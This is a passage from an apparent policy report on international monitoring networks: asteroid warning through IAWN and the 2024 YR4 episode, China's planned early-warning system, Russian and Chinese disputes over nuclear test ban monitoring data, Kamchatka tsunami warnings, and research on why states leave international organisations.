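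Brown and colleagues then used 20 years of data from the US sensors and infrasound to count the explosions of a kiloton or more. Objects tens of metres wide appeared to hit the Earth about ten times as often as telescope surveys implied. They warned that this estimate depends on a few very large events, but it is worrying, whereas Brown's result a decade earlier was reassuring. Both results relied on data that the military could have kept secret.

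The meteor probably played only a small part in the creation of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), though the two are often linked. A UN team had been working on the problem since 2001, and its final report, United Nations' *Near-Earth objects, 2012-2013* (2012), is dated 17 December 2012. A week before the explosion, UN Information Service's *The potential threat of asteroids among the key topics* (2013) announced that the team would present its recommendations in Vienna that month. The team was meeting there on the day of the explosion, according to CBS News' *United Nations reviewing asteroid impact threat*. The subcommittee that received the report endorsed it a week later, and the General Assembly followed in December. The meteor can therefore have sped up at most the last ten months of the process.

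The UN process created two bodies. IAWN finds asteroids and issues warnings, and NASA coordinates it. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the European Space Agency (ESA) chaired for its first decade, brings together space agencies to work out how to deflect an asteroid. Nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, *International cooperation in case of an asteroid impact hazard* (Kofler, 2022) listed NASA and the Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian, Israeli and Pakistani agencies among SMPAG's members.

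### From telescope to warning

Observatories around the world send the positions of the asteroids they see to the Minor Planet Center, a clearing house in the United States that the International Astronomical Union endorses. The positions are public. Three separate systems use them to calculate whether any asteroid might hit the Earth in the next hundred years: Sentry at JPL, Aegis at ESA's centre in Italy, and NEODyS, which began at the University of Pisa. Each has its own software and its own rules for how much to trust each observation, so a mistake in one should show up as a disagreement with the others. When a risk is more than trivial, the three teams compare results before publishing them.

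IAWN must issue a warning when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. SMPAG starts planning when an object larger than about 50 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting within 50 years, because evacuation is likely to work better than a space mission for smaller objects. Published accounts differ on how many years ahead IAWN's threshold applies. Koschny, Fast and Kofler (2024), in *About the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)*, give 20 years, while Farnocchia, Fenucci and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, give 50. The difference has not yet mattered, because the only asteroid to cross the threshold might have hit within eight years.

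Once IAWN's steering committee of about ten people agrees on the text of a warning, it goes to SMPAG's chair and to the UN's space office, which sends it to every member state. Koschny and colleagues expect that the news will usually be out already because the underlying data are public. The official notice gives governments one agreed account. Fixing the threshold in advance also means no country has to decide whether a warning would be in its interest while an asteroid is approaching.

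### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The ATLAS survey discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at 830,000 kilometres. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, big enough to wreck a city. Its orbit brings it back near the Earth every four years, and all three systems first estimated the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at close to 0.05 percent.

The systems' estimates soon diverged. On 8 January Sentry put the chance of impact at 0.13 percent, Aegis at 0.026 percent and NEODyS at 0.037 percent. Farnocchia and colleagues, who run the three systems, traced the gap mainly to how each weighted the observations. Sentry, for example, allowed for errors of up to a second or so in the observers' clocks, and the others at first did not. On 22 January, with the chance nearing 1 percent, the teams met online. They questioned observers about doubtful measurements and had some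 early images measured again, but each team kept its own method. On 27 January all three estimates were above 1 percent for the first time, and on 29 January IAWN issued its first formal warning.

The probability kept rising for another three weeks, which alarmed many people, but such a rise is normal. Astronomers predict a range of places where the asteroid could cross the Earth's path, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that range that the Earth takes up. New observations narrow the range, so the Earth takes up a bigger share if it is still near the middle. The probability falls only when the range has shrunk so far that the Earth lies towards its edge.

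Farnocchia and colleagues approximate the probability as

P ≈ c × (1 / (σ√(2π))) × e^(−μ²/2σ²)

Here μ is the distance by which the best estimate misses the Earth, σ is the uncertainty in that estimate, and c is the width of the target. Reducing σ raises P when μ is smaller than σ and lowers it when μ is larger.

On 18 February the centre of the asteroid's predicted range was about 120,000 kilometres from the Earth (μ), with a standard deviation of about 153,000 kilometres (σ). The target width is 16,200 kilometres, which is wider than the Earth because gravity pulls in near misses. These values give an impact probability (P) of about 3.1 percent, the peak that Sentry reported. The next day's observations cut σ to 126,000 kilometres and raised μ to 200,000, and the same formula gives about 1.5 percent, again matching Sentry. The probability fell because the Earth was now about 1.6 standard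 deviations from the centre of the range, up from about 0.8.

| Date in 2025 | Sentry | Aegis | NEODyS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 January | 0.58% | 0.99% | 0.82% |
| 27 January | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

By 20 February all three estimates were below 1 percent, and by 23 February the chance of impact was under one in ten thousand. IAWN issued its final notice on 24 February. The fall was the most likely outcome, but it was not certain. On 18 February the JPL team had simulated ten possible futures, and the probability rose above 10 percent in two of them.

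For another year the asteroid seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Moon, until the James Webb Space Telescope took new measurements in February 2026. On 5 March IAWN reported that the chance had dropped to zero. A week earlier the network's steering committee had decided that impacts on the Moon don't require a formal alert, according to IAWN's *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2026).

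In all, 63 observatories made 504 observations. Sharing them gave away almost no secrets, because the position of a rock in space reveals little about the telescope that measured it beyond its rough sensitivity. Rivals can therefore share asteroid data far more easily than seismic recordings. IAWN even had its members observe navigation satellites to check their clocks. India has refused to sign the test ban treaty, but its space agency recently joined IAWN.

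### China's own programme

China's space agency joined the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) in 2018, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's First Relay Tracking for Asteroid Warning Marks Major Progress* (2024). Since 2011, a US law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China's government or Chinese companies without special clearance. The law covers only bilateral work, whereas IAWN is a network that the United Nations recommended and each agency joined separately. Their observatories send measurements to a public clearing house rather than to each other.

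In September 2024 this data sharing worked within hours. The Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona spotted an asteroid about a metre wide, later named 2024 RW1, heading for Earth. A Chinese telescope was tracking it a little over six hours later, and others in Tibet joined in. The asteroid burned up harmlessly near the Philippines the next morning. It was only the ninth asteroid seen before it hit.

Chinese planners nevertheless do not want to depend on this arrangement. In *Response to Risk of Near-Earth Asteroid Impact*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) complained of China's low contribution and "limited voice" and argued that the gap threatened its security and its ability to make independent decisions. Wu Weiren is the chief designer of China's lunar programme, so the complaint carries weight in Beijing. By the paper's figures, the United States supplied over 98 percent of the data in the international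 catalogues, ESA 0.88 percent and Russia 0.08 percent. The IAWN committee's minutes from February 2026 list four official centres for calculating orbits, all American or European, and no attendees from Chinese or Russian institutions.

On 30 June 2026 China's space agency announced plans for its own early-warning network of telescopes on the ground and in space. The announcement gave few details, but *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids* (Jones, 2026) draws more from earlier Chinese papers. The simplest version would put one satellite 1.5 million kilometres closer to the Sun than Earth is, with ground stations in the northern and southern hemispheres. The satellite could spot asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun, as the Chelyabinsk asteroid did. A larger version would add satellites in three other kinds of orbit. China is also building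 a radar array near Chongqing that could track asteroids, a capability the United States partly lost when its Arecibo telescope collapsed in 2020. In 2027 it is due to launch a mission to crash a spacecraft into an asteroid and observe the result, much as NASA did with its DART mission in 2022.

The Chinese network would add to the shared one only if China publishes its observations. Observations from a new angle would reduce the uncertainty about an asteroid's orbit sooner, and a Chinese system for calculating orbits would provide another check on the three existing ones. NASA and ESA are planning infrared telescopes for the same point in space, so part of the Chinese system would duplicate theirs. Anne Virkki, an asteroid researcher at the University of Helsinki, told Jones she hoped that a Chinese mission would offer something the others lack and that China would share its data internationally.

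China would lose almost nothing in the short run by keeping its data to itself or leaving IAWN. The Minor Planet Center's catalogue is open, so Chinese scientists could still use everyone else's observations, and a UN warning would reach Beijing whether or not its agency belonged to IAWN. The participation condition therefore gives China little reason to stay, except that staying takes little effort.

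A complete break still seems unlikely. China would gain little by hiding the position of an asteroid that other countries' telescopes may find a week later, and if it had to persuade other governments to evacuate a region or accept a deflection mission, they would want to check its calculations. But the new network would remove China's dependence on American surveys, and that dependence is now its best practical reason to care how well the shared system works. Once the first satellite is working, anyone will be able to check the public catalogue to see whether China is sharing its measurements.

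### The deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. They argued that, because large impacts are so rare, the risk of someone misusing the technology might exceed the risk of a natural impact. This became known as the deflection dilemma. They favoured searching for asteroids but thought it dangerous to build deflection technology too early.

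The usual reply is that an asteroid would make a very poor weapon, and rough numbers support it. A push along an asteroid's direction of travel makes it arrive early or late, and over several years the shift grows to about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time. The change in speed needed to move it a distance d in time t is therefore roughly

Δv ≈ d / 3t

To turn a direct hit into a miss, the asteroid must shift by about one Earth radius, or 6,400 kilometres. With ten years' notice, that takes a change in speed of about 7 millimetres a second. Turning a miss into a hit takes a push about 130 times larger, nearly a metre a second, if the asteroid is due to pass at 830,000 kilometres, as 2024 YR4 did in 2024. To land within 100 kilometres of a chosen city, the push must also be accurate to about one part in 8,000. The asteroid would then take ten years to arrive, and observatories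 around the world would see it change course. A state with the rockets for this would normally also have nuclear missiles, which arrive in half an hour.

This is a strong reply to the worry about deliberate attack, but it has gaps. A close pass by a planet can magnify a small push enormously, so a few asteroids would need a much smaller push than the formula suggests. Watching for misuse works only for asteroids that people know about, and Jones reports a Chinese estimate that about 55 percent of those around 140 metres wide are still undiscovered. A government with a private survey could know of asteroids that others did not. Other countries therefore have a security reason, as well as a scientific one, to want new Chinese and American observations in the public catalogue.

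A botched or partial deflection is a more realistic worry. When astronomers do not know exactly where an asteroid will strike, the possible impact points form a narrow strip across the globe. For 2024 YR4, the strip ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. A deflection moves the impact point along the strip, and if the push is too weak, the asteroid could hit a country that had not been in danger. A government that acted alone to save its own territory could therefore endanger another country, and would struggle to prove it had not chosen the new target.

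*Responsibility to defend Earth as a core principle* concludes that present arrangements cannot prevent an unwanted mission by a single powerful state. SMPAG can only make recommendations, and these may themselves alarm people. In a 2023 exercise, it advised decision-makers that a nuclear explosive had the best chance of deflecting the imaginary asteroid, while suggesting further study of other methods. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in space. The United States and Russia are parties to it, but China never joined.

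## 2019 to 2026: the nuclear test network under political strain

Unlike an asteroid observation, a recording from the International Monitoring System (IMS) might implicate a state, which may be the one that runs the station. Since 2019 this has caused trouble over a Russian accident and a tiny tremor in western China. In the same period, Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty and the United States threatened to resume nuclear testing. No signatory has left the network, but some have interrupted the data they send.

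### Russian stations fall silent

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a test of an engine for a nuclear-powered missile at Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, sent radioactive particles into the air. Most of the IMS's seven working radionuclide stations in Russia soon stopped sending data to Vienna. Dubna and Kirov, the two nearest the explosion, stopped on 10 August, and Bilibino and Zalesovo, much farther east, on 13 August, according to The Independent. DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* adds a fifth, Peleduy.

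Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Lassina Zerbo, who then headed the organization, published the names of the stations that had stopped sending data and a simulation of where the wind would have carried the particles. In the simulation, the particles reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August, just as both stations stopped transmitting.

Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) took up the question of coincidence, and a rough version of the sum is easy to do. The network requires each station to work at least 98 percent of the time, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). If seven stations fail independently and each is down 2 percent of the time, the chance of finding five of them down at a given moment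 is

21 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98² ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 15 million, where 21 is the number of ways to pick five stations out of seven. Even if each station were down 10 percent of the time, the chance would be about one in 6,000.

This rules out five separate faults, but not a single shared fault, which is roughly Russia's explanation. A shared fault would not explain the timing, though. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, told DW that the silent stations were the ones in the path of air from the accident. The Russian defence ministry ran both the stations and the missile test, as Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out. Somebody very probably switched the stations off, though this has not been proved.

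Russian officials had already admitted the explosion and the release, so silence could hide only the details of the accident. A radionuclide station's filters show which isotopes are in the air, and the mix helps experts work out what kind of reactor they came from. By 26 August, a log kept at the University of Vienna (2019) listed fission isotopes that pointed to a reactor accident. For a few weeks, the stations' data could have revealed something to Russia's rivals about a secret weapon that had nothing to do with nuclear testing.

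At least one station was transmitting again by 20 August, according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). Peleduy and Bilibino were back by 23 August, so Bilibino was offline for at most ten days. Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo took longer.

Russia broke no binding rule. The treaty that requires hosts to send data is not in force, so they send it voluntarily, as the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, pointed out at the time. He also argued that the accident was no concern of the CTBTO, whose job is to look for test explosions. The CTBTO could ask for explanations and publish what it knew, but it could not impose a penalty. Russia kept its right to everyone else's recordings, which does not depend on sending its own. In terms of the participation condition, a host can reduce its exposure for as long as a secret is at risk without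 losing any of the benefits.

China, like Russia, has faced such complaints. A 2020 US State Department report accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute.

### Threats to resume testing

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In October 2023 its parliament voted to withdraw the ratification, and Vladimir Putin signed the law on 2 November. Russian officials presented this as matching the position of the United States, which has signed but never ratified. They said Russia would remain a signatory, keep its monitoring stations running and not test unless the United States did.

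When Russia withdrew its ratification, the number of ratifications still missing for entry into force rose from eight to nine, and hardly anything else changed. Russia could protest publicly without losing access to any recordings. If the negotiators had reserved the data for states that ratified, Russia would have lost its access, but the United States and China would never have been entitled to the data.

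On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said that the United States, which last tested in 1992, would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Russia also threatened to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). A year later, neither the United States nor Russia had openly done so. Daryl Kimball, who runs a Washington group that campaigns for the test ban treaty, said in October 2026 that no state was openly violating it (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

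The American threat to break the test-ban treaty did not extend to its monitoring network. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). They include the UN's climate convention, the International Law Commission and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments tell each other about their weapons sales. The CTBTO is not on the list, but the United States could still leave it, since the memorandum says that the review continues.

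### A tremor near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large cavities, a method known as decoupling, and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Washington had previously expressed only "concerns" about Chinese activity, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, and this was its first direct accusation that China had violated the treaty.

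China's foreign ministry called the claim "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. DiNanno had mentioned Trump's announcement immediately before describing the alleged tests, which gave the ministry some basis for calling the claim a pretext.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details of the alleged Chinese nuclear test. The event happened at 09:18 UTC and had a magnitude of 2.75. According to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, a station in Kazakhstan recorded it from about 450 miles (720 kilometres) away, and Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion at Lop Nur, China's old test site.

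The station belongs to the IMS, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The American government could therefore cite the signal publicly without revealing a secret source, and seismologists in other countries, including China, could examine the same recording.

Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor at the CTBTO, said on 6 February that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a Japanese commentary. On 17 February he added that the IMS had picked up two very small events at 09:18, twelve seconds apart (CTBTO (2026)). The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were "far below that level", so its data alone could not show what caused them. The two statements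 are consistent, but many readers will have taken the first as clearing China, which the second did not do.

Floyd gave coordinates about 60 kilometres apart for the two events, whereas Yeaw described one explosion. The discrepancy proves little, because signals this weak are hard to locate precisely.

NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs the large array built in the 1960s, detected a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time of the alleged test. Its compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with its shear waves, which shake the rock sideways. Explosions tend to produce that pattern, but earthquakes can too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS,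 found that satellite images of the site were also inconclusive. CSIS found only one nearby earthquake in public catalogues that day, a magnitude 4.1 that struck some 200 kilometres away, 80 minutes after the disputed event.

### Why small events stay ambiguous

The yield formula from the 1980s gives an idea of how small the disputed event was. With the same constant of 4.45 for old, hard rock, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to

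10^((2.75 − 4.45)/0.75) ≈ 0.0054 kilotons

or a little over five tons of TNT. A mine or quarry can set off that much ordinary explosive.

A decoupled bomb would have been larger. The best muffling on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, according to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study that Liang cites. The study expected a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. China tested at Lop Nur in granite and similar rock, so a muffled bomb that looked like five tons might have been 110 to 220 tons. These figures are rough because the formula comes from much bigger explosions, but they show that DiNanno's account is physically possible.

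Hiding a test in a cavity would also have been hard to engineer. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so 200 tons would need a radius of about 12 metres. Kitov adds that radioactive gas may escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. Only thick salt would contain the gas reliably.

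Most of the clues that separate explosions from earthquakes disappear at this size. The direction of the first movement helps only if stations on all sides record the event, and the surface waves are too weak to measure at a distance. An earthquake radiates its waves unevenly, so it can look like an explosion to a single station that lies where the compressional waves are strong and the shear waves faint.

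Small earthquakes are also very common, becoming about ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Kitov estimates that the International Data Centre (IDC) catches everything in this part of Asia only above about magnitude 4.0. Events should be about eighteen times as frequent at magnitude 2.75 as at 4.0, and analysts in Vienna do not list most of these smaller events.

Kitov searched the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 for missed events. The IDC's standard software detects sudden rises in energy above the background noise. Kitov instead used a computer to compare the waveforms of 76 known events in the region with the June recordings, because a matching shape can stand out even where the signal is weaker than the noise. The IDC's reviewed bulletin lists one event in the area for those three days, the earthquake that CSIS also found. Kitov's method produced 30,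 including 12 on 22 June.

Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests working hours at mines. They also cluster in places with a history of mining. No analyst has reviewed them yet, and Kitov does not identify any as a nuclear test. The exercise shows that the shared recordings contain many more small events than the official bulletin lists, but detecting them does not establish which, if any, was a bomb.

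A match with the recording of an old nuclear test at the same site would be much stronger evidence. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, two experts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in 2020 that using such recordings as templates might allow the IMS to detect new explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites.

An explosion in this range would have some military value. According to the Academy's study, tests below 100 tons can check a warhead's safety and help develop simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve implosion designs. If the 2020 event was an unmuffled explosion of about five tons, China would have learned much less from it than from a 200-ton test.

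Under the treaty, inspectors could settle such a dispute by drilling at Lop Nur and looking for radioactive residue, but only once the treaty is in force. Namibia is due to host a full rehearsal of an inspection in late 2026, though the CTBTO may not get to use the procedure. In the meantime, Kimball wants the nuclear-armed states to agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites. Campaigners proposed this in 2005, when some governments called it premature, and the head of the US nuclear weapons agency took up the subject in 2023. The superpowers' joint experiment in 1988 shows that such visits can work, although both sides wanted to end the controversy over yields at the time.

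### New stations and unpaid dues

In March 2026, a month after the accusation, engineers from the University of Alaska Fairbanks sailed to Palmer Station in Antarctica to build a solar-powered infrasound station for the IMS. They finished in 20 days, and it began sending data to Vienna the same month. On 5 October 2026 the CTBTO certified the station, the last one the treaty required of the United States. The university's team runs 21 other stations for the network.

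An older gap closed the same year, when engineers repaired the northern half of the hydroacoustic station at Diego Garcia. Its cable had failed in March 2014 about 190 kilometres offshore, according to a CTBTO poster by Haralabus. It was still broken in June 2017, when the CTBTO certified a station in the French Crozet Islands and declared the underwater part of the network complete (CTBTO (2017)). With the 2026 repair, all eleven hydroacoustic stations were fully working for the first time (CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026)). The United States operates the Diego Garcia station on an island that Britain administers, so no rival had any part in the delay. The broken cable kept instruments offline for far longer than the Russian defence ministry did in 2019.

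The network as a whole has grown slowly. In February 2026, 307 of its 337 facilities were certified, four more than in late 2021.

Funding is a continuing worry. In August 2026 the European Union complained in Vienna about a "zero nominal growth" budget, which stays the same in cash while prices rise, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). After five years of 3 percent inflation, for example, an annual budget frozen at $130 million would have lost about 14 percent of its buying power, or $18 million. The EU linked the budget to the share of time that stations deliver usable data, which falls if the CTBTO postpones repairs. It also told states in arrears to pay "without further delay" but did not name them.

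### The Kamchatka earthquake

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 29 July 2025 at 23:24 UTC. It was the largest in the Pacific since the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Russia was at war in Ukraine and under heavy Western sanctions at the time. The tsunami threatened Japan and the United States, so the earthquake tested whether the rivals would still warn each other.

Danila Chebrov, who works at the Kamchatka branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences' seismic survey, described the Russian response in slides for a CTBTO conference (Chebrov, in *The Kamchatka Earthquake of 2025, M8.8*). Russia's regional tsunami centre published its own timeline (OceanExpert's *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka*). The table compares both with the log that the director of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii presented (McCreery, in *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*).

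| Time after earthquake | Russian centres | Hawaii centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 6 minutes | Magnitude 7.0; alarm for the whole Kamchatka coast | |
| 10 minutes | Magnitude about 8 | Magnitude 8.0; threat message for Russia and Japan |
| 38 minutes | First gauge reading of the waves, 3 to 4 metres at Vodopadnaya | |
| 52 minutes | | Magnitude 8.7; wave forecast for the north-west Pacific |
| 1 hour 43 minutes | | Wave forecast for the whole Pacific |
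| 11 hours | Alarm lifted | |
| 26.5 hours | | Last threat message |

The first Russian estimate of magnitude 7.0 was far too low, since an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 releases about 500 times as much energy. The Russian staff declared the alarm anyway, more than half an hour before the first reading at Vodopadnaya, and nobody in Russia died.

The shaking overloaded the most sensitive Russian instruments as far away as Sakhalin, up to 15 degrees (about 1,700 kilometres) from the earthquake. Only the accelerometers, built for strong shaking, gave undistorted records. The US Geological Survey's earthquake centre provided a better magnitude estimate and the first analysis of how the fault had moved, and Chebrov thanks its staff twice. The Russian survey finished its own analysis of the fault after ten hours.

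According to Chebrov's slides, the American magnitude estimate of 8.8 came 15 to 20 minutes after the earthquake. That figure appears in the Hawaii log only after almost seven hours, so the Russian timing may be too early. Either way, the Russians relied on American results during the emergency. The US Geological Survey publishes those results openly, so Russia would have had them even if it had left every shared network.

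It is less certain that Russian data went the other way. The centre in Hawaii sent its first message in under ten minutes, which it could have done without Russian stations. Shemya, an American island at the western end of the Aleutians, is about 950 kilometres from the earthquake, and the fastest seismic waves cover that distance in two minutes. The first message put the earthquake at a depth of 74 kilometres, about twice the true figure. Nearby stations are the best guide to depth, so the error may mean that recordings from nearby Russian stations had little influence on the estimate, though early depth estimates are often poor.

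Once the waves were in the open ocean, the Hawaii centre used five deep-sea buoys in the north-west Pacific to check its forecasts, according to IOC's *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025). The IOC, UNESCO's ocean commission, coordinates the Pacific warning system. Its summary does not report whether Russian recordings reached foreign centres live. The warnings went out on time, but the published evidence does not show that the Russian stations made this possible.

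Scientists on both sides did share their results. For one aftershock on 30 July, EMSC, a European earthquake service, lists the Russian survey, the US Geological Survey and Ukraine's national data centre in Kyiv among the agencies that supplied data. On 13 August the warning centres held a joint online review. The IOC lists about 150 participants and has speakers' files from centres on Sakhalin and Kamchatka, as well as from Japan, China and the United States. *Observations and modelling of the Kamchatka tsunami* (Rabinovich, Tsukanova and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian government report, had co-authors from the Russian Academy of Sciences. It found that deep-sea instruments off Canada had recorded the waves 60 to 70 minutes before they reached the nearby coast of Vancouver Island.

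### The United States leaves UNESCO

A week before the Kamchatka earthquake, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026 (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025). UNESCO is the parent body of the IOC and approves the tsunami centres that may receive recordings from Vienna.

The US government runs the centre that sent the Kamchatka tsunami warnings to Russia, Japan and the rest of the Pacific, and the centre would have detected the earthquake whether or not the US was a member of UNESCO. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* nevertheless cites the warnings as an example of how membership keeps Americans safe. UNESCO supplies the agreed procedures, the meetings and the list of officials who should receive the warnings. The centre's messages carry a note that it issues them in support of the UNESCO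 system (National Weather Service's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025)).

The United States was previously outside UNESCO from 1984 to 2003, and it left again under the first Trump administration before rejoining under President Joe Biden, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*. The Hawaii centre kept issuing Pacific bulletins throughout the first absence, though some were slow. The IOC's statutes admit any state that belongs to any organisation in the UN system, so the United States can leave UNESCO and stay in the IOC. A membership list on OceanExpert includes it.

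The exit does not obviously affect the recordings from Vienna either, because the American centres already have UNESCO's recognition and their agreements with the CTBTO. It is more likely to do financial damage. Brookings estimates that the United States contributes $75 million a year to UNESCO, and the commission that runs the drills and training for poorer coastal countries will have to compete for the remaining budget.

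## Whether side benefits keep states in agreements

Civilian benefits, such as the tsunami warnings that use data from the test ban network, could persuade a state to join an agreement, discourage it from leaving, or lead it to obey the rules. Studies of other agreements offer fairly good evidence that benefits persuade states to join, mixed evidence about compliance, and hardly any evidence that benefits keep states from leaving. No signatory has left the test ban network in thirty years, but these studies give little reason to credit the civilian uses of its data.

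### How often states leave

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits from 534 organisations since 1914, of which about 80 percent were withdrawals and the rest forced suspensions. They drew the cases mainly from news reports and included only treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The Disaster Charter and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) would not qualify, because space agencies and observatories joined them without a treaty. Russia's monitoring stations going silent in 2019 would not count as an exit either.

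Leaving is rare. The record contains 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 countries each belong to 50 organisations. Of those 10,000 memberships, about one in 2,800 would end each year. At that rate, the 188 signatories of the test ban treaty would produce about two departures in thirty years:

188 × 30 / 2,800 ≈ 2

If departures were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about one in seven. This estimate is rough, because 50 is a guess and there were fewer countries and organisations in the early decades. Still, it suggests that the absence of departures from the network would not be surprising even if the network offered no civilian benefits.

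The states that do leave tend to be those whose preferred policies have drifted away from the other members', so they like the organisation less and have less hope of changing it from inside. States with declining power also leave more often, because their bargaining position will only get worse, while a rising state can wait. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore see withdrawal mostly as a form of bargaining. By some counts, governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that leave come back. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and dropped the threat before its notice period ran out.

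In their data, neither populism nor nationalism systematically predicts withdrawal, though other scholars find that nationalism matters. States are also no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring networks, but a network may also reveal members' secrets to each other, which an organisation can avoid even if it has strong powers to punish them.

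The evidence that states imitate each other's departures is weaker than it first looked. A 2019 study by the same two scholars ranked contagion beside disagreement as a main cause of withdrawal. Their 2026 paper treats most withdrawals as one-offs, except when a powerful state leaves first. Britain left the UN's industrial development organisation in 2012, and eight countries followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. The organisation's projects mostly help poorer countries, so these members lost few services by leaving. That fits the participation condition, but they may have left because they shared a low opinion of the organisation.

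Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas stress that leaving damages a state's reputation for keeping its commitments. The value of the services a state would lose, b in the participation condition, is not among the main causes of withdrawal they identify. Some of their cases suggest that powerful states care more about influence than about services. The 66 bodies that the United States said in January 2026 it would leave are mostly small ones where it has little say. It is staying in the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest vote. It also rejoined UNESCO in 2023 partly to stop China from gaining influence over global standards in its absence. A state that leaves loses its vote, so a vote is a fully excludable benefit, unlike a tsunami warning, which reaches everyone.

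Services may count for even less in a crisis. Between 1949 and 1952 the Soviet Union and its allies left several global organisations, including the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization, and formed their own regional ones. They did so despite having plenty of civilian reasons to cooperate on disease and food.

A departure does not usually destroy an organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubted that withdrawals and organisational death were linked in general, but found that the risk of death rises when a founding member leaves. A monitoring network is probably more vulnerable than most organisations, because a large country that leaves may take dozens of its sensors with it.

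Departures are rare, which makes all of this research harder. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, a study of how domestic politics affects withdrawal, notes that findings from detailed case studies may not hold elsewhere. Statistical studies cover more cases, but they have to explain a few hundred exits among a very large number of years in which a state stayed.

### Nuclear help in exchange for inspections

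The closest large precedent for rewarding states that accept monitoring comes from nuclear energy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and allow the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they can expect help with civilian nuclear technology. Other governments provide some of this help directly, and the IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides equipment, training and expert advice for projects ranging from nuclear power to cancer treatment, pest control and groundwater management. The United States is the largest donor. In *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a 2018 speech in Vienna, the American official Christopher Ford put its extra contributions since 2010 at more than $374 million.

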